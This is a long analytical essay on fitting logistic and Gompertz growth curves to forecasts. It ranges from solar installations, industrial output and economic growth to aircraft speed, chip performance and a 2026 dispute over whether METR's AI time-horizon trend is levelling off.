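The forecast also depended on how population density was measured. Much of western China is nearly uninhabitable, and counting only habitable land would have brought the country's ceiling down towards India's. Using India's ceiling lowers the 2030 forecast to 331 million vehicles, a total China has already passed. Estimates of the ceiling for rich countries have varied too, and one researcher raised Britain's from 660 to 900 vehicles per 1,000 people during the 1980s. The International Energy Agency (IEA) still built the model into its World Energy Outlook in 2007, according to an article on the website Resilience.

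### Comparisons of forecast accuracy

One car forecast that was accurate for China and poor for India is too little evidence to judge these curves. In 1995, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam ran a broader test. They fitted 17 growth curves to 25 series on the spread of telephones in different countries, holding back the later years to check the forecasts. The simple logistic and Gompertz curves forecast at least as well as most of the more complex ones. Meade and Islam later found that averaging several plausible curves was safer than relying on the best-fitting one.

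A 2001 review of the research concluded that no single curve is best for every product and that simpler curves tend to forecast better. It also found that a fixed ceiling, estimated from the data, is hard to improve on, which is a reason not to use a moving ceiling routinely. But telephones are an easy case for a fixed ceiling because almost every household eventually wanted one. The test would be different for a product that was still gaining new uses.

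More recent evidence is limited. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for work published between 1990 and 2022 that extrapolated technological trends, and only 25 of the 5,498 search results met their criteria. Growth curves were still among the most popular methods. Some researchers had begun to combine older methods with machine learning, but Tsai and colleagues thought it was too early to know whether the combinations forecast better.

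### Forecasts of solar power

For solar panels, even the ceiling of the growth curve is uncertain, because nobody knows how much of the world's electricity they could eventually supply or how much electricity the world will use.

In 2009 the IEA expected solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts (GW) to 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed 244 GW in 2016. By the end of 2025 it had reached 2,900 GW, according to de l'Epine (2026), who tracks the market for an IEA research programme. The forecast implied growth of about 12% a year, and the actual rate was about 35%. Hannam (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that there is now a book about the agency's underestimates of solar.

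Each new IEA outlook started from the latest figure for yearly solar installations and assumed they would stay roughly level, as if growth had just reached its inflection point. The IEA has pointed out that its main scenario only showed where existing policies would lead, which is a fair defence of any one edition. But governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so a reader who took the scenario as a forecast would have underestimated installations nearly every time.

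Forecasters also missed the slowdown that followed. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the trade body SolarPower Europe showing that yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Each later rate is about 0.375 times the one before, which is almost exactly the Gompertz pattern. Extending it gives growth of 4.5% in 2026 and a ceiling of a little over 700 GW a year.

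Installations are falling instead. Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 by the agency's own count. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installations Set For 1st Annual Decline In 2026* (2025) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF had forecast 649 GW for 2026, a dip of under 1%. BloombergNEF still expected that total in August 2026, but cut its forecast to 556 GW at the end of November.

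The main cause was a rule change in China, where the government made developers sell their power in competitive auctions instead of paying them a fixed price. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) puts China's installations at 243 GW, 37% below 2025. The regular pattern in the three growth rates contained no information about the rule change.

Total capacity is still growing by nearly a fifth a year. If yearly installations peaked in 2025, a logistic curve would put the final total at between 5,000 and 6,000 GW, and a Gompertz curve at 7,000 to 8,000 GW. But the IEA expects installations to recover to 632 GW in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. On the IEA's path, the total would be about 5,800 GW by then and still growing by more than 600 GW a year, so it would pass the logistic ceiling within a few years. The IEA is again forecasting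 little growth in yearly installations, with 2030 almost exactly at the 2025 level. It has better grounds this time, since installations have fallen, but its record is a reason to expect this forecast to be too low.

### National curves for wind and solar

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, studied individual countries instead of the world as a whole. Among the 60 largest electricity markets, which produce 95% of the world's electricity, they fitted logistic and Gompertz curves wherever wind or solar had passed 1% of supply and was growing steadily. They focused on the largest yearly increase, in percentage points of total electricity supply, rather than the ceiling.

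The largest yearly increase is rK/4 on a logistic curve and cK/e on a Gompertz curve, where K is the ceiling and r and c are growth-rate constants. A logistic with a ceiling of 20% of supply and an r of 20% a year grows by at most one percentage point a year, and so does one with a ceiling of 40% and an r of 10%. Data from around the inflection point can therefore determine the steepest slope while leaving the ceiling uncertain by a factor of two.

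Most of the countries with steady growth were already past their inflection points. Peak growth averaged 0.8 percentage points a year for onshore wind and 0.6 for solar. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own account for the Breakthrough Institute, reports that Ireland reached 2.6 points a year for wind and Chile 1.8 for solar. Among large countries, the fastest were Britain, at 1.5 for wind, and Japan, at 1.1 for solar. In about a quarter of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C, solar grew by more than 3.3 points a year worldwide, three times Japan's peak rate.

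Cherp and colleagues found that countries which adopted wind and solar later moved through the early stages more quickly but did not reach higher maximum growth rates. They argued that whatever had delayed wind and solar in a country, such as weak institutions or cheap fossil fuel, also held back their growth afterwards. Others had argued the opposite, that late starters would grow faster by learning from the pioneers, and that climate models underrated solar because its costs were falling so fast.

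Later data count against the solar half of this result. Solar's share of Chile's electricity rose from about a tenth in 2020 to about a fifth in 2023, or about three percentage points a year, well above the maximum fitted to the country's earlier data. In Pakistan, a late starter with about 240 million people, solar rose from about 4% of grid supply in 2021 to 14% in 2024, as households and factories bought cheap Chinese panels to escape an expensive and unreliable grid. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose from about 5.5% in 2023 to 6.9% in 2024, faster than it had ever risen in Japan, the fastest large country in the study.

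The warning to the scenario builders has held up better. Even in 2025, a record year for installations, solar's share of world electricity rose by only a little over half the 3.3 percentage points in those scenarios, and yearly installations are now falling.

Spain's solar power shows how a fitted plateau can mislead. Spain built solar plants very quickly in 2008, then cut its subsidies, and solar stayed near 5% of its electricity for most of the next decade. A curve fitted in 2017 would have used data from both sides of the inflection point and a long plateau, which is more than Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb requires. Solar now supplies about a fifth of Spain's electricity. The ceiling lasted only as long as panels needed a subsidy that the government would not pay.

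### What moves the ceiling

Falling prices have driven most of solar power's growth. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford compared past model projections with actual costs between 2010 and 2020. On average the models had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none had them falling by more than 6%. They actually fell by 15% a year. Each price cut brings in buyers for whom solar did not pay before, so if a model assumes the price stops falling, its market stops growing too. In this market a price cut raises m, the eventual size of the market, whereas in the 1994 version of the Bass model it only speeds up adoption.

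There is also a physical reason for solar to level off, which is that panels produce power only when the sun shines. In a sunny country that uses a steady 100 GW, where panels average 20% of their full output over the year, 100 GW of panels would cover all demand at noon and 20% of electricity use overall. The country would have to store or export most of the noon output from any further panels, or switch those panels off. With enough storage, 200 GW of panels could supply close to 40% of electricity, but without it the second 100 GW would add much less than the first.

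Several markets seem to be near this point. De l'Epine expects solar to cover over 20% of electricity demand in probably more than ten countries in 2026. According to Øvrebø, BloombergNEF sees several large markets reaching saturation, with operators having to switch plants off for more hours and getting lower prices for the electricity they do sell. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) describes negative prices and voltage problems as routine. But this ceiling applies to solar without storage, and batteries have been getting cheaper too. India now requires storage alongside new large solar plants.

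New uses for electricity also increase demand for solar panels. Electric cars charging at midday use power that would otherwise be wasted. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that electric cars made up about one in four new cars sold worldwide in 2025. It also reports that electricity use is growing much faster than total energy use, so even if solar's share of the market stayed fixed, more panels would be needed every year. New markets may matter more than either. De l'Epine does not expect annual installations to reach 1,000 GW until markets in Africa and Latin America develop, and so far they have bought few panels.

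## Performance limits and successive technologies

Forecasters also fit saturating curves to measures of a technology's performance, such as aircraft speed or the number of transistors on a chip. A ceiling on performance is harder to know in advance than the number of households in a country, and it matters less if a better technology arrives before the old one reaches it. Similarly, economists working between the wars found that the growth of nearly every industry's output slowed as the industry aged, while the economy as a whole kept growing.

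### Slowing industries in a growing economy

In 1930 Simon Kuznets fitted logistic and Gompertz curves to the output of industries in several countries. Growth had slowed in nearly all of these industries. Kuznets thought that the most important inventions tended to come early in an industry's life, leaving less to improve later. Large industries also found it harder to pay for further expansion, depended on suppliers that grew more slowly, and faced new competitors abroad.

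In *Retardation in the Growth of Industries* (1934), Burns followed 104 series of American production from around 1870 to 1929 and found that growth slowed in 92 of them. He calculated each industry's growth rate over overlapping periods of about a decade and fitted a trend to those rates, rather than using Kuznets's curves. For pig iron, trend growth was 8.5% a year in 1875, 7.2% in 1885 and 5.9% in 1895. The rate falls by about 1.3 percentage points each decade, so it eventually drops below zero and output shrinks. On a Gompertz curve, the rate would fall by the same proportion each decade and never reach zero.

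Burns wanted a curve that could turn down because his industries almost always began to shrink soon after they stopped growing. He gave little weight to other researchers' good fits because most of their data came from industries that were still expanding. This objection is fair, since a rising series cannot show whether a plateau or a decline will follow.

Burns's trend for pig iron peaks in 1943, but he warned readers not to treat such dates as predictions. American output peaked in 1973, at about twice its 1929 level, and has since fallen by about three quarters. The slowdown he measured also depended on the years he chose. For coal, it was 0.9% a decade if the data started in 1850 and 1.7% if they started in 1820.

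Burns attributed most of the slowing to progress elsewhere in the economy. New products took spending away from old ones, and better machines needed less raw material. The coal industry, for example, slowed partly because the machines that used coal were quickly becoming more efficient. Power stations burned 6.4 pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1902 and only 1.68 pounds in 1929.

Slower growth in individual industries did not mean that the economy was slowing. Burns (1934), in *The Growth of Total Production*, found that the two best indexes of American output grew by 3.7% and 3.8% a year between 1870 and 1930, about twice as fast as the population. Suppose an old industry makes up 90% of an economy and grows by 2% a year, while a new one makes up 10% and grows by 10%. The economy grows by 2.8%. About thirty years later, the old industry's growth has slowed to 1% and the new one's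 to 8%, but the new industry makes up half of the economy, so the economy grows by 4.5%.

Both indexes showed a slight slowdown, but they left out many of the newest industries. Burns concluded that any real decline in the growth rate was probably small, and that the rate might even have risen. Later figures fit this view. According to the Cato Institute, American output per person grew by an average of 1.96% a year from 1870 to 2010. Kuznets (1967), in *Population and Economic Growth*, reported similar rates of 15 to 20% a decade for several rich countries and attributed them to a rapidly growing stock of tested knowledge. Kuznets (1973), in *Modern Economic Growth*, divided economic history into epochs, each defined by an "epochal innovation".

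### The envelope of S-curves

The same thing can happen within a single measure of performance. Suppose four generations of a machine follow one another, each on a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. Their midpoints are 20 years apart, and each improves by 30% a year at first. The last column gives the performance of the best machine available.

| Year | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Best |
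|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | – | – | 5 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 0.1 | – | 9.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 95 | 47 | 1.2 | 95 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 953 | 474 | 953 |
| 70 | 10 | 100 | 998 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,526 | 9,526 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9,975 | 9,975 |

The best machine's performance rises tenfold every 20 years, from 5 in year 10 to 5,000 in year 70. That is exponential growth of about 12% a year, although no single generation grows exponentially for long. Engineers call the curve along the tops of the S-curves the envelope. Without a fifth generation, performance stays near 10,000, while the exponential would reach 50,000 by year 90.

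A curve fitted only to the best machine's performance cannot predict whether a successor will overtake it. In both year 60 and year 80, the best machine is at 95% of its ceiling and improving by 1.4% a year. But in year 60 a successor already has half the best machine's performance and is improving by 29% a year, while in year 80 there is no successor. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to generation 3 in year 60 would correctly estimate that generation's ceiling but be wrong about later performance by a factor of ten.

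Looking at the next generation helps, but a new successor is easy to dismiss. In year 50, generation 4 has a performance of 25, while generation 3 has 500. The forecaster also has to decide how much higher the next ceiling is, and the tenfold steps in this example are an assumption. One 2026 fit to AI data multiplies S-curves together instead of taking the best one, and it has the same problem.

### Airspeed and computer chips

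The official speed record for aircraft that take off under their own power followed an envelope for over half a century and then stopped.

| Year | Aircraft | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin monoplane | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 755 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,530 |
| 2026 | unchanged | 3,530 |

The air speed record rose by about 5% a year from 1913 to 1939, when the fastest aircraft had piston engines and propellers. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and the piston record has risen by only about 13% since 1939. Jets took over during the 1940s, and the overall record rose by almost 6% a year from 1939 to 1965. It rose by 0.5% a year from 1965 to 1976, and nobody has broken it since.

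The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 125 million in its Pentium 4 in 2004 and 208 billion in Nvidia's Blackwell processor in 2024. Part of the increase comes from larger chips, and Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon in one package. But most of it comes from smaller transistors, which manufacturers made possible by repeatedly switching to shorter wavelengths of light to print circuits.

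The clock speed of the same chips, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from 0.74 million in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 billion, an increase of only 63%. Whether progress in computer chips continued or slowed sharply therefore depends on the measure used.

The airspeed record was rising faster in the years before 1965 than in the years before 1939, and clock speeds were doubling about every two years just before they stalled. A forecaster who fitted a logistic or Gompertz curve to either series at that point would have found little or no slowdown, and so no useful estimate of the ceiling.

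Knowing the mechanism would have helped more, because heat limited both aircraft speeds and chip clock speeds. Air that stopped against the nose of an SR-71 reached a little over 400°C. At twice the speed it would have reached about 1,600°C, close to the melting point of titanium. In chips, smaller transistors had long needed lower voltages, so they could switch faster without making the chip hotter. By about 2005 the voltage could hardly fall any further without current leaking. Pat Gelsinger of Intel had warned in 2001 that, if existing trends continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor.

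Heat alone does not explain the airspeed record, though, because the jet had a successor. The rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Airspeed differed from chips partly because each increase made flying more expensive, whereas each new generation of chips made transistors cheaper and brought in more customers to pay for the next one. By the 1970s, satellites and missiles could also do much of the work of a very fast aircraft.

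This explanation is easier to give in hindsight. In the 1960s the American aviation regulator expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, apart from a few Soviet aircraft that flew briefly. Engineers also expected chipmaking to reach the limits of optical printing long before it did. A forecaster in 1965 could have asked whether the next step made the product cheaper or more expensive for its buyers. The answer would have suggested the right forecast in both cases, but two cases are too few to show that the test is reliable.

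### Fitted ceilings for whole economies

If industries come and go while total output keeps growing, fitting a ceiling to the total should work poorly. Economists have still expected a ceiling several times. In an address published in March 1939, Alvin Hansen argued that the American economy faced lasting stagnation because population growth was slowing and no new territory remained to settle. Fogel (2005) recounts that the recession of 1945 lasted only eight months, an expansion of 37 months followed, and unemployment was below 3% by 1953. American output is now more than fifteen times its 1939 level. The debate about stagnation nevertheless went on for decades.

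The Cato Institute's 2015 volume on the growth slowdown was more careful, forecasting slower growth instead of a ceiling. Dale Jorgenson and colleagues projected that output per person would grow about 1.0% a year over the next decade, and John Fernald and colleagues projected about 1.4%. It grew about 2% a year in the decade to 2024, close to the long-run average.

In 2013 the Polish economist Witold Kwaśnicki fitted logistic curves to world output. Data since 1980 give little support for a nearby ceiling. Output roughly tripled between 1980 and 2019, yet it grew about 3% a year in both the 1980s and the 2010s. If output had been at 20% of a logistic ceiling in 1980, tripling would have brought it to 60% and halved the growth rate. A much higher ceiling would have caused no visible slowdown, so the data cannot rule one out.

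Growth in national output can also slow smoothly without a ceiling. Elitzur described more than 200 years of American and British output with curves whose growth slows but never stops. These curves needed at most two more constants than an exponential, and usually only one.

In 2002 Modis applied the logistic curve to complexity, using a list of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the increase in complexity it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed quickly by another therefore counted as a large increase. He fitted a logistic to the result and found that the present was near its midpoint, which meant that the next milestone would not come until the 2030s.

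The quality of the fit depends on the list of events, because Modis measures complexity as the inverse of the gaps between their dates. People who compile such lists remember recent events in more detail, which shortens the recent gaps. Fitted S-curves tend to place the present at the midpoint anyway. The forecast is also hard to score, since someone would have to decide whether large language models, for example, are as important as the transistor.

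### A Gompertz curve from a shrinking population

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives a Gompertz curve from a model, whereas in all of the fits above, the curve came first and the explanation afterwards. His model is related to Kremer's, in which more people have more ideas, and he uses it to ask what happens if the population falls.

Write A for the stock of knowledge and N for the population. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population, and the population shrinks at a constant rate η:

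(dA/dt)/A = αN

N = N₀e^(−ηt)

The constant α measures how much each person adds to the growth of knowledge. Putting the two equations together gives a growth rate of αN₀e^(−ηt). If g is the growth rate at the start, which equals αN₀, then the growth rate at time t is

ge^(−ηt)

This is the defining property of the Gompertz curve, with η as the speed of decay. The ceiling follows from the usual formula:

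A* = A₀ exp(g/η)

If income per person rises in proportion to knowledge, it has the same growth rate and levels off in the same way. With g at 2% a year and η at 1% a year, the ceiling on income per person is e² times today's level, or about 7.4 times.

| Year | Population (today = 100) | Growth in income per person | Income per person (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 61 | 1.2% | 2.2 |
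| 100 | 37 | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 14 | 0.3% | 5.6 |
| 300 | 5 | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| Long run | 0 | 0% | 7.4 |

A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever will live as many person-years in total as today's population would in 100 years. It will therefore discover only as much as today's population would in a century, which at 2% annual growth multiplies knowledge by e². Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

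The ceiling is very sensitive to η. Income levels off at 28 times today's level if the population shrinks by 0.6% a year, as it eventually does in IIASA's central scenario, but at 6.2 times if it shrinks by 1.1% a year.

In this model, growth slows as time passes, regardless of how much is already known. An invention that doubled knowledge overnight would therefore also double the ceiling, so the ceiling does not measure how much there is to discover. A forecaster who saw only the income figures could fit a Gompertz curve perfectly and wrongly conclude that technology was approaching its limits.

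The exact Gompertz depends on an implausible assumption, which is that a given number of people always raises knowledge by the same percentage. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for well over a century while the number of researchers has increased enormously. Jones therefore also considers a version in which ideas get harder to find:

(dA/dt)/A = αN^λ A^(−β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Jones takes values from a study of research productivity, either β = 3 with λ = 1, or β = 2 with λ = 0.75. With g at 2% and η at 1%, the formula

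A* = A₀(1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

gives ceilings of 1.9 and 2.5 times today's level, instead of 7.4. The curve is no longer a Gompertz, because the growth rate falls faster than exponentially. It also levels off sooner. Knowledge gets halfway to its ceiling in 43 or 66 years, compared with 126 years in the simple version. Jones's printed half-lives of 85 to 250 years, for growth and population decline of 1% each, are too long. They match a decline of 0.5%.

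Growth now slows both as time passes and as knowledge accumulates. With β at 3, doubling knowledge overnight would raise the ceiling by only 26%. The ceiling exists only because the population is falling. If the population stayed constant, knowledge would keep growing forever, though more and more slowly as ideas became harder to find. At the same β, it would reach 1.9 times today's level after 100 years and 3.9 times after 1,000 years.

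Some replies to Jones would raise the ceiling without removing it. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a post on the blog For Our Posterity, quotes Jones's own suggestion of "finding new Einteins" among people who have had little chance to do research, such as women and people in China and India. If this doubled research effort immediately, g would be 4%, and the ceiling would rise from 7.4 to about 55 in the simple version, but only from 1.9 to 2.4 with β at 3. The post also attributes 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since the 1950s to temporary factors, so 2% may be too high a starting rate.

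Another reply is that the population need not keep shrinking. Groups with many children could become most of the population, and Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. New discoveries could also cut the death rate to almost nothing. Some economists have argued that a shrinking population would get richer anyway, because each person would have more machines and buildings. Jones answers that this works only if the population falls faster than capital wears out. Capital wears out at 3 to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by about 1% or less.

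Research by machines would change the model most. If machine research effort never falls below the equivalent of 10% of today's population, the growth rate in the simple version declines towards 0.2% a year instead of zero. Income passes the old ceiling of 7.4 after about 175 years and keeps rising. With β at 3 and constant machine effort, growth keeps slowing but income has no ceiling. If machine effort instead grew by 10% a year and counted as much as human effort, knowledge would eventually grow by a third of that, or 3.3% a year. In 2022 Jones raised the possibility that AI could do research, and by 2026 AI systems were proving major open conjectures in mathematics.

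Jones says the model is not a forecast. It also leaves out the possibility that a small population loses knowledge, as the Tasmanians forgot how to make bone tools. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, a shrinking population would end up with falling living standards instead of a plateau.

### Physical limits

A physical limit can show that a trend must end, and by what date at the latest. A pound of good coal contains about 3.8 kilowatt-hours of heat, so no power station can use less than about 0.26 pounds for each kilowatt-hour. Coal use per kilowatt-hour fell by about 5% a year between 1902 and 1929. At that pace it would have reached 0.26 pounds in the late 1960s, so someone in 1929 could have known that the trend would end by then. The average American power station did stop improving around that time, but at about a third of the theoretical maximum efficiency.

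The airspeed record stopped even further from its limit, at an eighth of the roughly 28,000 km/h at which an aircraft would be in orbit. The trend up to 1965 would have reached that orbital speed in about 2002. A curve fitted with this physical limit as its ceiling would therefore have given a forecast that was much too high.

The choice of measure can also make a limit look closer or further away than it is. In his introduction to Burns's *Production Trends in the United States Since 1870* (1934), Wesley Mitchell notes that John Smeaton and James Watt cut the coal a steam engine needed from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 9, and that no genius could cut another 21 pounds. But the theoretical minimum is about 0.2 pounds, so the work from each pound of coal could rise more than fortyfold from that level. Good modern power stations have achieved about an eighteenfold rise.

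Even a law of physics may give a ceiling that moves. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold/T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the limit is 66%. For a gas turbine at 1,600°C it is 84%. The law is the same in both cases, but better materials and a different working fluid raised the limit that applied. Flash memory changed in a similar way. In the mid-2010s manufacturers found that they could hardly make the memory cells any smaller, so they stacked them, and chips now have more than 200 layers.

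Limits on the whole economy are much further away than the fitted ceilings. If world energy use grew by 2% a year, in about 450 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No invention could keep energy use growing at that rate for much longer unless people left the planet. This does not give a date when incomes must stop rising, because output per unit of energy has also been growing for decades.

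## The 2026 dispute over AI capability trends

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted saturating curves to the best-known measure of AI progress and concluded that it might soon level off. The US population took half a century to pass the ceiling Pearl predicted, but this measure changes so quickly that the new forecast could be checked within months.

### METR's time horizon

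METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has a model attempt the same task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

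In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These rates equal growth of 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The estimate since 2024 was rough, because the older set of tasks gave 109 days. Only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

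### The inflection point of June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had fitted the same kind of curve a year earlier and found an inflection point far in the future.

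The leading models released just before and just after the fitted inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's older data. The fitted ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point, so it must be roughly 200 minutes.

The logistic had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means it was typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the same 15 models they had used for fitting, and the logistic has three adjustable constants, one more than the exponential.

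The larger problem is the scale. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons in minutes and then compared the two by their errors in minutes. That comparison was bound to favor their curve, which was fitted to minimize those errors. It also gives far more weight to long horizons. In the older data, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1 Codex Max one of 173. Putting GPT-4 at twice its true value adds 29 to the squared error, while missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max by 10% adds 299. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of models from 2025, and the first five years of growth hardly affect it.

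Their second model has a mechanism. It splits a model's horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the gain from training it to reason step by step before answering, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves in the release date, and r applies only to models with such training, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. On this account, bigger models and more data drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning training drove the growth after that. In the fit, the inflection point of the base curve is in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve is in June 2026. The model has six constants, fitted to 15 data points, and its error was 204, still below METR's 340.

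Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a time α apart. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the curves' growth rates add. Each curve contributes its full growth rate before its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. If each curve's full rate is 1, the product grows at a rate of k at first and at about k − x/α at time x in the middle phase, then levels off after the last inflection point.

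Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base, but the growth rate falls throughout. Suppose there are three parts, each with a maximum growth rate of 100% a year, and their inflection points are in years 4, 8 and 12.

| Year | Parts still growing | Doubling time of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.9 months |
| 6 | 2 | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 1 | 8.3 months |
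| 14 | 0 | 5.7 years |

METR's doubling times had shortened from 196 days to 131 and then 89. Doubling times do not shorten in a product of this kind, but they can in the fitted model, because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and a large amount later. In that case, the theorem does not cover the model. As with the envelope of aircraft speeds, such growth lasts only while new S-curves keep appearing.

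Ge and colleagues say that they did not set out to make a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth is plausible, that the errors are not fairly comparable, and that the multiplication of the two parts still needs testing. They also say that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive, which only knowledge of the field can answer. They are right about this, and it makes the fit less important. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which states that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

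### The models that came next

The first contrary measurement already existed for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released less than a week after the last model in the fitted data. METR estimated the model's horizon at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks, but the 95% range was 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this measurement alone could not rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate of its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is well above the simple logistic's ceiling. METR's newer tasks had raised the horizons of recent models by up to 55%, but removing that increase still leaves the low end at about 200 minutes.

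The two-part model held up a little longer. It stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, when that trend would have reached five or six hours. The reasoning curve was then about halfway to its ceiling, so it could at most double the total. That implies a ceiling of perhaps 10 to 12 hours if the base curve had stopped growing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and both fitted ceilings have proved too low.

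This does not mean that every forecast of faster growth did well. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is only a little more than one doubling in nine months. But the two figures are a poor guide to the pace of growth, because they come from different tasks and the first is very uncertain. Starting from the bottom of the February range gives a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's.

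Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. After Opus 4.6 she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure is far closer to her first forecast. The new tasks may be harder than those she had in mind, and her second guess may still prove right for the stronger models that companies have not released. Judging by public results, though, she revised her forecast too far in response to one noisy measurement.

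### What a time horizon measures

Many other AI trends use test scores, which cannot exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from March 2026, criticized Ethan Mollick, a management professor, for drawing exponential curves through such scores. One of the curves, for a test of professional work called GDPval, would have passed 100% around 21 April. The objection is sound, but the post also treats the flattening of these scores as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. Scores have to flatten near 100% however fast the AI improves, because few questions are left to get right.

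The choice of scale can make the same progress look saturating or exponential. If a model's score goes from 50% to 90% to 99%, its odds of getting a question right go from 1 to 9 to 99. The percentages flatten while the odds keep multiplying by about ten. On a logarithmic scale, the odds form a nearly straight line, like the one Fisher and Pry drew for market shares. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess, where the Elo rating is a logarithm of the odds of winning. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, concludes that benchmark scores can only rank models, so they cannot show whether progress is speeding up or levelling off.

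METR used the time horizon to get around this, because an hour of human work is a unit that means something outside the test. But each extra hour may not be equally hard for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, but that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. A slightly better model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes much more improvement.

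This weakens any reading of METR's chart in which equal steps are equal progress, but it does not support the claim of a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's underlying ability without converting it to minutes, the points fell almost exactly where METR had put them. Their warning is about future measurements, because the longest tasks take about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond that. A stretch of longer tasks that were equally hard would make the horizon leap, and a stretch where difficulty rose unusually steeply would make it stall, even if AI kept improving at the same rate. An S-curve fitted to such a stall would have a ceiling set by the tasks, not by a limit on AI.

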